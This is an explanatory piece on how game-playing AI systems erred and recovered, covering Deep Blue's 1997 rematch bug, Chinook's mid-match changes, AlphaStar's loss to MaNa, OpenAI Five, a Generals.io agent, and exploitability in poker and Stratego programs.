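IBM's team rebuilt the machine for the rematch in New York in May 1997. It could now evaluate about 200 million positions a second, roughly twice as many as before. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin had worked full-time on its chess knowledge since August 1996. The machine's designers, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), also credit its complex evaluation function and its strong emphasis on search extensions, which make a program look further ahead along selected lines. Schaeffer and Plaat thought the new Deep Blue made fewer and less serious errors.

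### The rook move in game one

Kasparov won the first game of the rematch. He gave up a rook for a bishop and a pawn, and eventually had two connected pawns close to promotion. On move 44, Deep Blue moved its rook to d1, which did nothing to stop them. Kasparov advanced a pawn to the seventh rank, and Deep Blue's team resigned.

Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief designer, wrote in his book *Behind Deep Blue* that the machine was going to play 44...Rf5, a check that would have prolonged the game, but that a bug made it play 44...Rd1 instead. A forum thread, *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, quotes the passage. The same bug had made a smaller version of the machine throw away a pawn in a training match. Hsu's colleague Joe Hoane fixed it that night, after it had troubled the team for more than a month.

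Murray Campbell, another of the designers, gave a similar account in a 2014 interview on UALR Public Radio. He said that Deep Blue was calculating a move to prolong the game as long as possible, but at the last second switched to a completely different move, which he described as random. The statistician Nate Silver had already made the story famous in his book *The Signal and the Noise*, for which he interviewed Campbell. NBC News' *Glitch may have helped supercomputer beat chess champ in historic match* summarises the book's version, in which the engineers thought they had fixed the bug before the game.

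Hsu and Campbell agree that a bug replaced the move the program would otherwise have played. Hsu also names that move and says the bug was fixed overnight. Silver's book adds details that are less certain. For example, Campbell offered its explanation of how the replacement move affected Kasparov only as his theory.

Deep Blue's position was already lost when the bug made it play 44...Rd1, so the bug did not decide the game, and the move was not a blunder under the strict definition. Campbell said that any chess expert could see the machine was going to lose in the long run. Schaeffer and Plaat report that later analysis found a draw for Deep Blue after the exchange of queens on moves 34 and 35. If that analysis is correct, Deep Blue blundered somewhere in the next nine moves, before it played 44...Rd1.

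### Did Kasparov resign a drawn position in game two?

Deep Blue outplayed Kasparov in the second game, and he resigned after its 45th move, rook to a6. Chess players on the internet soon found that 45...Qe3 would have brought his queen close to White's exposed king and threatened perpetual check, an endless series of checks that makes the game a draw. When his team told him the next day, Kasparov thought for five minutes and agreed that he had missed a draw.

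Schaeffer and Plaat attribute Deep Blue's error to the horizon effect. The drawing line was slightly longer than the program could search, so it did not see that rook to a6 allowed a draw by repeated checks. Searching a few moves deeper might have been enough to find it.

Analysis with later engines has not clearly settled whether the position was a draw. In *Komodo 8*, Albert Silver (2014) revisited the match with an engine that was stronger than Deep Blue even on a smartphone. In a 2017 forum thread, *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, a player named Kanizsa cited that article for grandmaster John Nunn's verdict of a draw, but said that Kasparov now calls the position lost in his own book, *Deep Thinking*. Another participant replied that 45...Qe3 draws, even though engines initially give White a large advantage.

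Such a score would be weak evidence of a win, because an engine keeps counting White's extra material until its search reaches the repetition. Deep Blue apparently made this error. The board still had 20 pieces, far too many for a tablebase. The published analysis makes a draw seem somewhat more likely, but nobody has proved it. If the position was a draw, Deep Blue's last move may have been a blunder. A participant in the thread, using the engine Stockfish 8, suggested that a queen check or an exchange of queens would have been stronger. Because Kasparov resigned, Deep Blue won even if the move was an error.

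### The escape in game five

Kasparov drew the next three games, although he had good chances to win two of them. In game four, he reached an endgame that looked winning, and later analysis found at least one win he had missed. In game five, Deep Blue offered an odd exchange of queens that gave Kasparov the better pawns and the initiative, and many grandmasters expected him to win.

Deep Blue saved the game with a perpetual check of its own. It could not save its pawn on g7, as The Independent's *Chess* explains, so on move 39 it moved its knight to e4 instead. Kasparov took the pawn and later pushed his own g-pawn towards promotion. Deep Blue did not try to stop it and brought its rook, knight and king up to Kasparov's king at the edge of the board. The players agreed to a draw after Deep Blue's 49th move, when Kasparov's pawn was one step from becoming a queen. A new queen would not have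 helped him, because Deep Blue's rook could keep checking his king.

This time the program's search reached the checks, so it could let the pawn advance. Albert Silver's *Komodo 8* (2015) compares Deep Blue's logs with the newer engine, starting with game five, and reports that Kasparov missed a win. If he missed it in this game, Deep Blue recovered from a lost position by finding the drawing line after his mistake.

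### Did the faulty move decide the match?

According to the popular story, Kasparov couldn't understand 44...Rd1 in game one, took it for a sign of very deep calculation, and was so shaken that he resigned too early in game two and didn't win another game in the match. The story is plausible up to a point, because a player who believes his opponent sees everything is more likely to assume there's no perpetual check. If Kasparov had drawn game two and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3.

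However, the evidence that the rook move had this effect is weak. The Verge's *Computer glitch may have led to Deep Blue's historic win* (2012) quotes Campbell saying only that the bug "may have made Kasparov misunderstand the capabilities of Deep Blue". Schaeffer and Plaat, writing in 1997 before the story became popular, describe an exuberant Kasparov taking questions from the audience after game one. They thought the machine had played exactly as he expected.

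Kasparov himself, writing shortly after the match, blamed game two, which he said had left "a scar in my memory" and kept him from concentrating in later games. He was amazed that Deep Blue had passed up a position with a decisive short-term advantage to play its 37th move, bishop to e4, which he thought only the world's best players could find. He couldn't understand how a machine could play that move and then miss a draw a few moves later, and he suggested that a human had intervened. ChessBase's *Deep Blue's cheating move* treats the bug in game one and the suspicious move in game two as separate matters. It quotes the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan saying that a refined defensive move, apparently the one in game two, "sent Garry into a tizzy".

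Schaeffer and Plaat found nothing mysterious about the combination. Deep Blue had spent about 15 minutes on bishop to e4 instead of its usual three. Its first choice was to win material with its queen, but deeper search showed that Kasparov would get good play in return, so it searched for a better move. Its search was deep enough to cover all of this but stopped just short of the perpetual check at the end.

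The final game fits the popular story even less well. Kasparov lost in 19 moves after playing 7...h6, which allowed a well-known knight sacrifice. Schaeffer and Plaat thought he had mixed up the order of two moves, and The Independent agreed. Kasparov later gave another explanation, quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*. He said he knew about the sacrifice but expected Deep Blue to retreat the knight, because machines didn't give up a piece without a concrete gain in sight. When it took the pawn immediately, he concluded that its team had put the move into its opening library. If his explanation is true, he lost because he underestimated Deep Blue, not because he was overawed by it.

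The match has other possible turning points. The Independent wrote that game five stifled Kasparov's spirit, although Schaeffer and Plaat describe him as already dejected after game four. They attribute his defeat mainly to Deep Blue's improvement, his poor preparation and his choice of unfamiliar openings. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* calls the idea that the bug won the match speculation. The rook move may have contributed to Kasparov's resignation in game two, but nothing he said at the time supports the claim that it decided the match.

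### Whose recoveries were they?

Deep Blue lost game one and won game two the next day, after Hoane had repaired a bug. The repair can't explain much of the improvement, because the bug had struck when Deep Blue's position was already lost. After game one, Benjamin was convinced from his earlier tests that the machine could play much better than it had. The better play in game two probably came from the year of preparation before the match. Deep Blue improved even though Kasparov had aimed for a closed position, with few open lines for the pieces, where it was reputed to be much weaker. Hsu's book also discusses other, disputed changes between games, so the program in game two may have differed by more than the bug repair.

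The Chinook team changed their program much more often during the 1992 match:

| When | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before game 13 | New rule about loose men | A win in game 14 |
| Before game 21 | Removal of the error that slowed the search | Four draws, then the loss of game 25 |
| After game 22 | Code to prevent the freeze | No further freezes |
| Before game 29 | Altered search settings and a bias against published moves | Eight draws |
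| Before game 37 | A preference for keeping pieces on the board | Two draws |
| Before game 39 | Further altered settings | The loss that ended the match |

The new rule about loose men is the hardest to assess. The team's overnight tests showed that it did no harm but not whether it helped. Schaeffer wrote that he would always wonder whether it had helped Chinook win game 14, but he gave more credit for that win to an earlier repair. Just before the match, Chinook had lost to a player named Cravens at the US Open, which exposed a long-standing error in how the program judged positions where one side was a piece down. After the team fixed the error, Chinook won its next five matches.

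The team made the later changes to get Chinook to play more adventurously because it was a game behind, knowing that this could backfire. Before game 37, they hoped that more pieces on the board would create complications, but Chinook soon announced a draw. In game 39, it rated the new move 18-15 a hundredth of a piece above a drawing line, played it, and reached a lost position. Schaeffer still thought the move was the best chance, because a draw would have been of little use.

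A handful of games could not tell the team whether such changes improved the program. Before the match, they had tested a version with new draughts knowledge against the old one, and it won 53.5% of the games, which Schaeffer did not consider significant. With so little time between rounds, they had to rely on their own judgement. (Libratus, a poker program from 2017, later did some of this overnight repair work itself.)

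Opponents also had reason to want a program to stay the same. Hsu explained in *Kasparov vs. DEEP BLUE* that when two moves had equal scores, the machine took whichever it found first. A player who had beaten it could in theory repeat the same moves and win again, but its many processors didn't always finish in the same order, so it might choose differently the second time. Kasparov's comeback in 1996 depended on finding general weaknesses, which would remain even if the processors finished in a different order.

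Repairs could also lead to losses. When Tinsley withdrew in 1994, the grandmaster Don Lafferty replaced him and drew the match against Chinook, with one win each and 18 draws. Lafferty won game eight after Chinook badly misjudged a position. Two months later, an outside researcher working with Chinook's code found that one of its rules used "and" where it should have used "or". The team had introduced the mistake that summer while fixing a different bug, found when Chinook played Tinsley at the US Championship.

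## How do systems fail in real-time strategy games?

In a real-time strategy game, players gather resources, build forces and fight without taking turns. The best-known AI systems for such games are DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2. Both faced professionals in 2018 and 2019. Their problems came mainly from habits that lasted many minutes, whereas analysts could trace several of Chinook's and Deep Blue's errors to a single move.

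### What differs from a board game

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy the main building in the other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero. A game runs at 30 frames a second for about 45 minutes, and OpenAI Five chose an action on every fourth frame. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that this came to about 20,000 decisions per game, more than a hundred times as many as in Go. At a typical step, the program chose from between 8,000 and 80,000 actions.

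OpenAI Five had to act every 0.133 seconds. AlphaGo could spend a minute on a move and use search to correct a poor move from its policy network. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar played without a tree search, so they acted on their networks' choices without checking them first.

Both games also hide most of the map. Players see only the area around their own units and buildings, so they have to scout or guess what the opponent is doing elsewhere.

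Early choices may take many minutes to do any harm, which makes them hard to learn from. In training, OpenAI Five multiplied a future reward by γ, a number slightly below 1, for each step of delay. Berner and colleagues convert γ into a time horizon, H = T/(1 − γ), where T is the 0.133 seconds between decisions. With a horizon of 180 seconds, a reward ten minutes away counts for about 4% of its full value, so an early choice that loses the game ten minutes later has little effect on training unless it also lowers the reward sooner. With a horizon of 12 minutes, the same reward counts for about 43%. When the team continued training a skilled agent with longer horizons, the agent won more often against its starting version. The gains continued up to the longest horizons they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, but became smaller.

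A blunder is hard to define in a real-time strategy game because most steps matter little on their own. A hero that steps the wrong way can usually turn back 0.133 seconds later. The serious mistakes are usually those the program keeps making. If a program did make one serious blunder per thousand decisions, it would make about 20 in 20,000 steps and could hardly win against good opponents.

### AlphaStar's ten wins

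StarCraft II players choose one of three races, build a base and an economy, and try to destroy the opponent. DeepMind trained AlphaStar to play one race, the Protoss, on one map. The network first learned to imitate human games and then improved by playing against other agents.

In December 2018, AlphaStar played two professionals in secret and beat each 5–0. Dario "TLO" Wünsch played Protoss, which is not his usual race, according to AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz was a much harder opponent, and DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) ranks him among the ten strongest Protoss players.

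The two professionals could learn less from these games than Lee Sedol had from his against AlphaGo. DeepMind drew a different agent from a pool for each game, so a player who had worked out one agent's habits did not face it again. The ten wins are good evidence that the agents were strong, but they don't show much about how any one agent would have done against a professional who had studied it.

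### The live game

MaNa played AlphaStar again on 24 January 2019, during the broadcast in which DeepMind announced the earlier results, and this time he won. He repeatedly harassed the agent with a warp prism, a flying transport that can drop a few units into an enemy base and pick them up again. Such a raid may do little damage, but it can bring the opponent's army home, which delays any attack and gives the raider time to build. A defender can avoid this by leaving a few units at home or by building something that can shoot down the transport.

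A participant in the forum thread *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) observed that AlphaStar responded to the warp prism in the same way every time, and that MaNa recognised and exploited this. AI Impacts likewise attributes the loss to "a blatant failure of the AI to manage its units sensibly". AlphaStar's army consisted mainly of Stalkers, a mobile ranged unit. The news post that opens the thread reports that MaNa scouted carefully and won with an overpowering army of Immortals, which are strong against Stalkers.

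The system's mistake was to keep defending the same way against a raid that MaNa could repeat with little loss. Defending against one raid is reasonable, so it would be hard to name a single decision that lost the game.

### Why did AlphaStar not adjust?

A human professional would probably have changed his defence after the second or third raid. AlphaStar seems to have had the information to do the same. In an online question session, Vinyals, one of its lead researchers, said that the network keeps track of all the actions it has taken and all the places its camera has visited.

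But remembering the raids helps only if the network has learned how to respond to them. AlphaStar's network, like AlphaGo's, did not learn during play, so it could change its defence mid-game only if it had learned to do so in similar situations in training.

One spectator on a forum thought AlphaStar had practised against versions of itself that mostly didn't make major changes of plan during a game, and another never saw it scout and then react to what it found. Both had watched only a few games, but their opinions fit the way DeepMind trained the system. If no opponent in training kept returning with a transport, AlphaStar would have had little chance to learn how to respond. It also played without search, so it could not work out a response during the game.

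### Was the camera to blame?

The live game also differed from the earlier ones in how AlphaStar saw the map. In December, the agents read the game's data directly and could observe every visible unit at once. The agent that played in January had to move a camera, as humans do, and could see and act only within the current view. Engadget's *DeepMind AI AlphaStar goes 10-1 against top 'StarCraft II' pros* (2019) reports that this agent had trained for just seven days and that DeepMind had not been able to test it against a professional before the broadcast.

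DeepMind's measurements suggest that the camera made little difference. The camera agent reached a rating above 7,000 on an internal leaderboard, almost the same as an agent trained with the old view. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had beaten the professionals through better decisions, not because of its view of the map. But DeepMind based this rating on games against its other agents. If none of them used MaNa's tactic, an agent vulnerable to it could get the same rating as one that wasn't.

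Participants in the thread also suggested that MaNa knew better what to expect after five defeats, or that this agent was weaker than the others. One game is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. The camera seems unlikely to have caused the repeated defence, because the agent noticed the raids and responded to them. But the camera may have made it harder for AlphaStar to defend its base while attacking elsewhere.

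### Opponents built to find weaknesses

DeepMind had tried to prevent such weaknesses through its training method. StarCraft resembles rock-paper-scissors in that no single strategy beats all the others. An agent that trains only against the latest version of itself may forget how to beat earlier strategies as it learns to beat new ones. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaStar in a league, which kept frozen copies of earlier agents as opponents and regularly added new ones.

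The agents in the league had different objectives. One might have to beat a particular rival, while another had to beat a range of rivals and build many units of a certain type. Early in training, agents favoured risky surprise attacks, but they gave these up as the league improved. DeepMind trained the agents for another week between the matches with TLO and MaNa, and ran the league for 14 days in all. It then calculated which mixture of agents was hardest for the rest of the league to exploit, and chose the final agents from that mixture. The calculation covered only tactics that agents in the league already used, so a professional could still use a new one.

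Later in 2019, Vinyals and colleagues described a revised AlphaStar in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature*. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) summarises AlphaStar's new league as consisting of main agents, main exploiters and league exploiters. The main exploiters trained only to beat the current main agents, and the league exploiters looked for weaknesses shared across the league. An exploiter could be useful even if it was a poor all-round player, because if it kept winning with one trick, the main agents had to learn how to stop it.

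The revised AlphaStar played on the game's public ladder with a camera-like view. It reached Grandmaster, the highest level, with all three races and was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. It faced many more human styles there than in the eleven games against two professionals. But the strongest professionals are in the remaining 0.2%, and ladder players seldom play a long series against the same agent. The ladder results therefore cannot show whether someone as good as MaNa could still have found and repeated a winning tactic.

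### OpenAI Five's losses in 2018

OpenAI Five lost two exhibition games at The International, the annual Dota 2 world championship, in August 2018. It was still early in its main training run, which lasted from 30 June 2018 to April 2019.

Berner and colleagues describe a weakness of the early versions that could explain these defeats. The program preferred large group fights to gathering resources for later. If it gained an early advantage, it often won in under 20 minutes. If its opponents avoided early fights, the program could fall far behind with "no way to recover" and lose slowly, often after more than 45 minutes. They describe the early versions in general, so applying this explanation to the two games at The International is an inference.

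Self-play may have helped preserve this habit. The program played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. If all these versions tended to fight, it would have had little practice against patient opponents. The reward function may also have contributed, because it gave credit for events such as deaths and collected resources as well as for winning. Berner and colleagues think these extra rewards probably influenced the program's style.

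### What changed before the match with OG

OpenAI's team kept training the same system for another eight months and changed it about every two weeks. They used a method they called surgery, which enlarges a trained network or adapts it to a new version of the game while preserving its skill. Without surgery, they would have had to restart training after each major change. One addition was buyback, which lets a player pay to bring a dead hero back immediately.

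The program also began to concentrate resources on its strongest heroes, as human teams do. It still fought in large groups when it had a big advantage, but it now avoided fights and gathered resources when it was behind. This addressed the main weakness of the early versions. The team made more than twenty changes to the program while training continued, so it is hard to credit any one of them with the improvement.

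On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. The match used a restricted form of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without certain items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules also made some of the program's decisions, such as the order in which its heroes bought items. The restrictions applied to both teams, but they reduced the number of unfamiliar situations OG could create.

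OpenAI Five was still far from perfect when it beat OG. The team later trained another agent, Rerun, from scratch in the final version of the game, using about a fifth of the computing power. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

### The public event

Berner and colleagues accepted that one match could not show how OpenAI Five would perform against everything human players might try. From 18 to 21 April 2019, they let the public play against it, partly to find out whether creative play could beat it consistently. It won 99.4% of its 7,257 games against 3,193 teams.

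That figure includes games that the human team abandoned, sometimes straight after choosing heroes. OpenAI Five never abandoned a game, so the researchers counted all of these as wins for it, and they made up 3,140 of its 7,215 wins. Without them, it won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%. The human teams would probably have lost most of the games they abandoned, so leaving them all out makes the program look slightly weaker than it was.

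Twenty-nine teams beat OpenAI Five, with 42 wins between them, so between 1 and 13 teams won more than once. If every team had the same 0.6% chance of winning each game, a team that played twice would win both games only about once in 30,000 attempts. The repeat winners were probably much better than the average team, had found a weakness they could exploit repeatedly, or had played many games. The totals alone are not enough to tell which.

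The high win rate measures average-case strength, or how well a program does against ordinary opponents. The teams that beat it repeatedly tell us more about its worst-case strength, because a single reliable method would make the program lose regularly once other players learned it.

### An agent that played the same opponents for months

Straka and colleagues provide newer evidence from Generals.io, a simpler, browser-based strategy game. Two players spread their armies over a grid, and each tries to capture the other's starting cell, called the general. They move simultaneously every half second. Each player sees only their own cells and adjacent ones, but a scoreboard shows each side's total land and army units.

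The agent learned through self-play alone, without imitating human games or training in a league as AlphaStar did. It received a reward only for the final result, unlike OpenAI Five. From 8 April to 8 June 2026, it played 1,147 rated games on the public ladder and won 946 of them, or 82%. None of the 24 opponents who played it at least ten times won more games than they lost.

Straka and colleagues later extended its records against the two highest-rated humans to 20 September:

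| Opponent | Agent's wins–losses, 8 April to 8 June | Later games | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mithraaaa | 184–65 | 5–2 | 189–67 |
| shimatetsu | 25–17 | 7–1 | 32–18 |

The researchers used the same trained version throughout, so the two players, who knew it was a program, could study an opponent that didn't change. If either had found a reliable way to beat it, the agent's results should have got worse. They didn't, but 15 later games are too few to rule out a weakness. Based on a statistical estimate from the agent's games against humans, a player would need a rating of about 132 to match it, with a margin of error from 120 to 151. Its highest-rated human opponent peaked at 109.

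The agent still lost 201 ladder games. Straka and colleagues do not analyse why, and say only that small early mistakes in Generals.io can grow into decisive disadvantages. This can happen because, under the game's rules, each ordinary cell a player owns produces one army unit every 50 turns, or 25 seconds. If one player has five more cells than the other at that point, the five extra units can take five more empty cells, which makes the lead ten cells by the next production turn. The lead can keep doubling this way if there is enough empty land and the opponent does not respond.

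The researchers' checks make some other explanations unlikely. They replayed 10,000 recorded games in their simulator, and the board matched the real game's after every turn, so the agent probably did not train under the wrong rules. Slow decisions are also an unlikely cause, because the agent usually needed only about 32 of the 500 milliseconds available to choose a move. The researchers do explain one defeat outside the ladder, in an unrated series that the agent won 22–1 against an earlier program called zero v3. A connection failure on their side caused that loss, so it is not evidence about the agent's play.

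Their study of the network suggests one way a human might mislead the agent. In a self-play game, part of the network seemed to track where the enemy general might be. After first contact with the enemy, it focused on three possible places. By turn 55, without seeing the opponent again, it had settled on the farthest one. The researchers think this is because an opponent at either nearer place could already have attacked. This inference is sensible against a copy of the agent, but it could be wrong against a human who deliberately waited. Nobody knows whether any of the 201 losses happened this way, but the team has released the replays, so other researchers could check.

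Straka and colleagues conclude that an agent can become superhuman at this game without training against a varied population of opponents. They base this on games against people and existing programs. They report no test against an opponent trained only to beat their agent, though such tests have exposed serious weaknesses in Go programs.

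## How do systems fail when information is hidden?

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five could not see most of the map, but they also had to act quickly and plan far ahead. In poker, Stratego and Fog of War chess, players take turns, and most of the difficulty comes from hidden cards or pieces. Errors in these games are harder to define and find because a player has to choose one action that suits many possible positions, without knowing which is real.

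### Why a good decision can lose

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's Flag. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both, and usually the lower-ranking one leaves the board. Suppose a player has a 90% chance of winning an attack on an unknown piece, and a win would help them as much as a loss would hurt them. The attack is clearly right, but one time in ten the player loses a valuable piece, and perhaps the game.

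The player could not have known how this attack would end, though it might look like a blunder to someone who could see all the pieces. A fairer test is whether the decision lowered the player's expected result, given what they could know at the time. This test requires probabilities for the hidden pieces, which depend on how the opponent tends to place and move them.

When information is hidden, a decision also has to fit with what the player would have done in other situations. If a poker player bets heavily only with strong cards, an attentive opponent will fold to every heavy bet, and the strong cards will earn little. The player needs to bluff sometimes, by betting heavily with weak cards, so that the opponent can't safely fold. The value of a bluff therefore depends on how often the player bluffs. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*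 (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with chess and Go, where it is enough to choose the move that leads to the most valuable position.

### Exploitability

A player who always acts the same way in the same situation gives away information. Players can avoid this by using a mixed strategy, which means choosing between actions at random with set probabilities. A strategy's exploitability is how much more an opponent who knows those probabilities could win on average against it than against perfect play.

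Take rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. Perfect play earns each side 0 on average. Suppose a program plays rock 50% of the time, and paper and scissors 25% each. The opponent's possible replies have these average results:

| Opponent's choice | Against rock (50%) | Against paper (25%) | Against scissors (25%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
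| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +0.25 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.25 |

The best reply is to play paper every round, which wins an average of 0.25 points a round, so the program's exploitability is 0.25. If the program played each option a third of the time, every reply would average 0 points and its exploitability would be 0. When both players use this equal mix, neither can gain by changing strategy, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

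Match results can hide exploitability. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible, but it breaks even on average against an opponent who plays all three moves at random with equal probability. It starts losing only when an opponent notices the pattern and switches to paper.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move at random with equal probability cannot be exploited, but also wins nothing on average from someone who always chooses rock. A poker program that plays near equilibrium does better, because its opponents lose chips through many of their mistakes even if it doesn't try to exploit them. It can therefore win a long match without studying its opponents.

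### Claudico's losses at poker

Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played four professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in spring 2015. Each player has two private cards and shares up to five others on the table. A player facing a bet can fold (give up the hand), call (match the bet) or raise. "No-limit" means that players can bet any number of their chips. Claudico lost about 733,000 chips over 80,000 hands, or roughly nine chips a hand, with the larger of the two compulsory starting bets set at 100.

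There are only 1,326 possible two-card hands, as Sokota and colleagues note, so a program can consider them all. The many possible bet sizes were a bigger obstacle because they made the full game far too large to solve. Claudico's designers therefore computed a strategy for a simplified game with a few bet sizes. When an opponent bet a different amount, the program treated it as one of those sizes.

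An opponent can exploit this by bluffing. Suppose there are 100 chips in the pot, and the opponent bets b chips with cards that will lose if the program calls. The bluff wins 100 if the program folds and loses b if it calls, so the program has to call at least 100/(100 + b) of the time to make bluffing unprofitable. This is 50% for a bet of 100 and about 57% for a bet of 75.

If the simplified game has bets of 50 and 100, and the program treats a bet of 75 as 100, it will call only half the time. An opponent who bluffs with 75 then wins the 100-chip pot half the time and loses 75 chips the other half, for an average gain of 12.5 chips. If the program treats the bet as 50 instead, it will call two-thirds of the time. Bluffs of 75 then lose money, but the opponent's strong hands earn more than they should. A player who works out which way the program rounds can profit in either case.

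Sam Ganzfried, one of Claudico's designers, described hands in which it folded after putting in more than half its chips. The rounding had led it to use a strategy meant for a much smaller pot. The professionals also criticised the hands it chose for its largest bluffs. Bluffing is better with a card that the opponent would need for a strong hand, and Claudico took too little account of this.

### How Libratus repaired itself overnight

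Carnegie Mellon's next program, Libratus, played four professionals in January 2017. It won about 1.77 million chips over 120,000 hands, or nearly 15 chips a hand. The match used mirrored deals to reduce the effect of luck. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, who built Libratus, described its methods in *Science* the following year.

Libratus also began with a strategy for a simplified game, computed with counterfactual regret minimisation. This method tracks how much better each alternative would have done. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the program plays rock and loses to paper. Paper would have tied, which is 1 point better, and scissors would have won, which is 2 points better. The program adds these amounts, called regrets, to running totals and chooses its next action in proportion to the positive totals. If these are the only regrets so far, it plays paper a third of the time and scissors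 two-thirds. Over many rounds against itself, its average play approaches an equal mix of rock, paper and scissors. In poker, the method keeps similar totals for every decision.

During a hand, Libratus reduced the rounding problem by solving the later part of the game again with the opponent's actual bet included. Early in a hand, too much of the game remained for this, so it still rounded. This was the part of its strategy that it repaired at night:

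1. It collected the bet sizes that the professionals had used early in their hands and that its simplified game lacked.
2. It ranked them by how often the professionals had used them and how far they were from the nearest size it already had.
3. A supercomputer calculated responses to the highest-ranked sizes overnight and added them to the strategy.
4. When an opponent used one of those sizes again, Libratus used the new response and no longer had to round.

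In the invented example, this would add the bet of 75 to the simplified game. The program would then call about 57% of the time, and the opponent's bluff would earn nothing on average.

The professionals received logs of Libratus's hands each day and looked for weaknesses in the evenings. But when they repeatedly tried an unusual bet size, Libratus gave that size higher priority for repair. It used their bets only to choose which gaps in its own strategy to fill first, not to exploit their mistakes. This made the repairs relatively safe, because a strategy designed to exploit one opponent is usually more exploitable itself.

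Chinook's engineers had chosen and tested their overnight changes by hand, whereas Libratus applied a repair procedure that its designers had written in advance to the gaps the professionals found. That procedure could fix only the kind of weakness it was designed to find, so a bug in the code or an error elsewhere in the strategy could have gone unfixed for the whole match.

Libratus had no neural network. Its nightly repairs added new calculations to a stored strategy, whereas DeepMind had to retrain AlphaGo's networks to correct its misjudgments. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, mistakenly lists Libratus among the successes of deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error.

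Dharna and colleagues also report that Libratus outplayed the professionals with aggressive "overbets" (bets larger than the pot) at a time when top players didn't use them this way. Claudico's very large bets had looked like obvious errors two years earlier. An unusual bet is therefore poor evidence of failure by itself, since it may work well if the rest of the strategy supports it.

### How Ataraxos searches without seeing the pieces

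Stratego has more than 10^33 possible arrangements of the pieces, so a program can't go through them all as it can with poker hands. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that the number of hidden arrangements makes search intractable for existing methods. DeepNash, the DeepMind program it introduced, did not use search.

Ataraxos, the program that Sokota and colleagues built, does search, but it first learned from about 163 million games of self-play. Hidden information can send this kind of training "around in circles", as Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) puts it. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a program that plays too much rock will learn to play paper against its copy, then scissors, and then rock again. To deal with this, the researchers made large changes to the strategy early in training and small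 ones later. They also pulled the strategy towards random play and gradually weakened this pull. When they weakened it too quickly, the program's play became too predictable, which often made it easy to exploit.

A separate belief network estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are, based on what the program has seen so far in the game. Ataraxos uses it before each move:

1. The belief network generates plausible arrangements of the hidden pieces. The number of arrangements is about 1,000 divided by the number of legal moves.
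2. The program plays out about 1,000 short continuations. Each begins with one of the legal moves in one of these arrangements, and the move network then chooses the next 39 moves for both sides.
3. For each legal move, the program averages the value estimates at the ends of its continuations.
4. It raises the probabilities of moves with high averages, lowers the others, and picks a move at random using the new probabilities.

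The last step uses this formula:

new probability ∝ (e^q × ρ^α × π^β)^(1/(α + β))

Here q is the move's average value on a scale from −1 to 1, π is the probability that the move network gave it, and ρ is its probability under a simple random strategy. The numbers α (0.002) and β (0.02) control how strongly the result stays close to ρ and π. If two moves have the same π and ρ but one has a q 0.01 higher, the program plays that move about 1.6 times as often (e^(0.01/0.022)).

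Without the π term, the same small difference would make the better move about 148 (e^5) times as likely, so the program would nearly always play whichever move the search rated slightly higher. When Sokota and colleagues tested this version, its rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, far below the 2,095 of the move network without search. Search can therefore weaken a program that relies too heavily on its results. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search then fits quirks of the move network that other opponents don't share.

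The belief network could also fail. It learned from games that Ataraxos played against itself, so a human who arranges or moves pieces differently could mislead it. The researchers randomly switched off parts of the network during training to help it cope with unfamiliar play. When they tested the search with beliefs that assume the opponent plays at random, the rating fell to 2,148, although the margins of error overlap slightly. The search still seemed to help with these much cruder beliefs, so moderately wrong beliefs may do only limited harm.

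### The match against Pim Niemeijer

Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, over three weeks in July 2025. It won 15, drew four and lost one. *Nature* published the results in its 1 October 2026 issue, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*.

The researchers designed the match to give Niemeijer a chance to find weaknesses. They told him that Ataraxos would not adapt to his play, and they spread out the games so that he could rest and prepare. He earned a fixed fee plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Another former world champion, Vincent de Boer, thought the program had a large handicap because only Niemeijer could adapt.

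The size of this handicap depends on how exploitable Ataraxos is. Its strategy was fixed but mixed, so it chose a new starting arrangement at random for each game and chose each move at random from the probabilities its search produced. If these probabilities were close to an equilibrium, Niemeijer would have gained little even by knowing them all.

The online Ataraxos game archive has replays of all 20 games, including the one that Niemeijer won. Ataraxos may have lost that game without making an error, because luck plays a large part in Stratego and strong players lose to each other more often than in chess. To find out, an analyst would have to judge each decision by the information available to the program at the time. A replay that reveals every piece makes this harder, because a reasonable risk can look foolish once the viewer knows what the hidden piece was.

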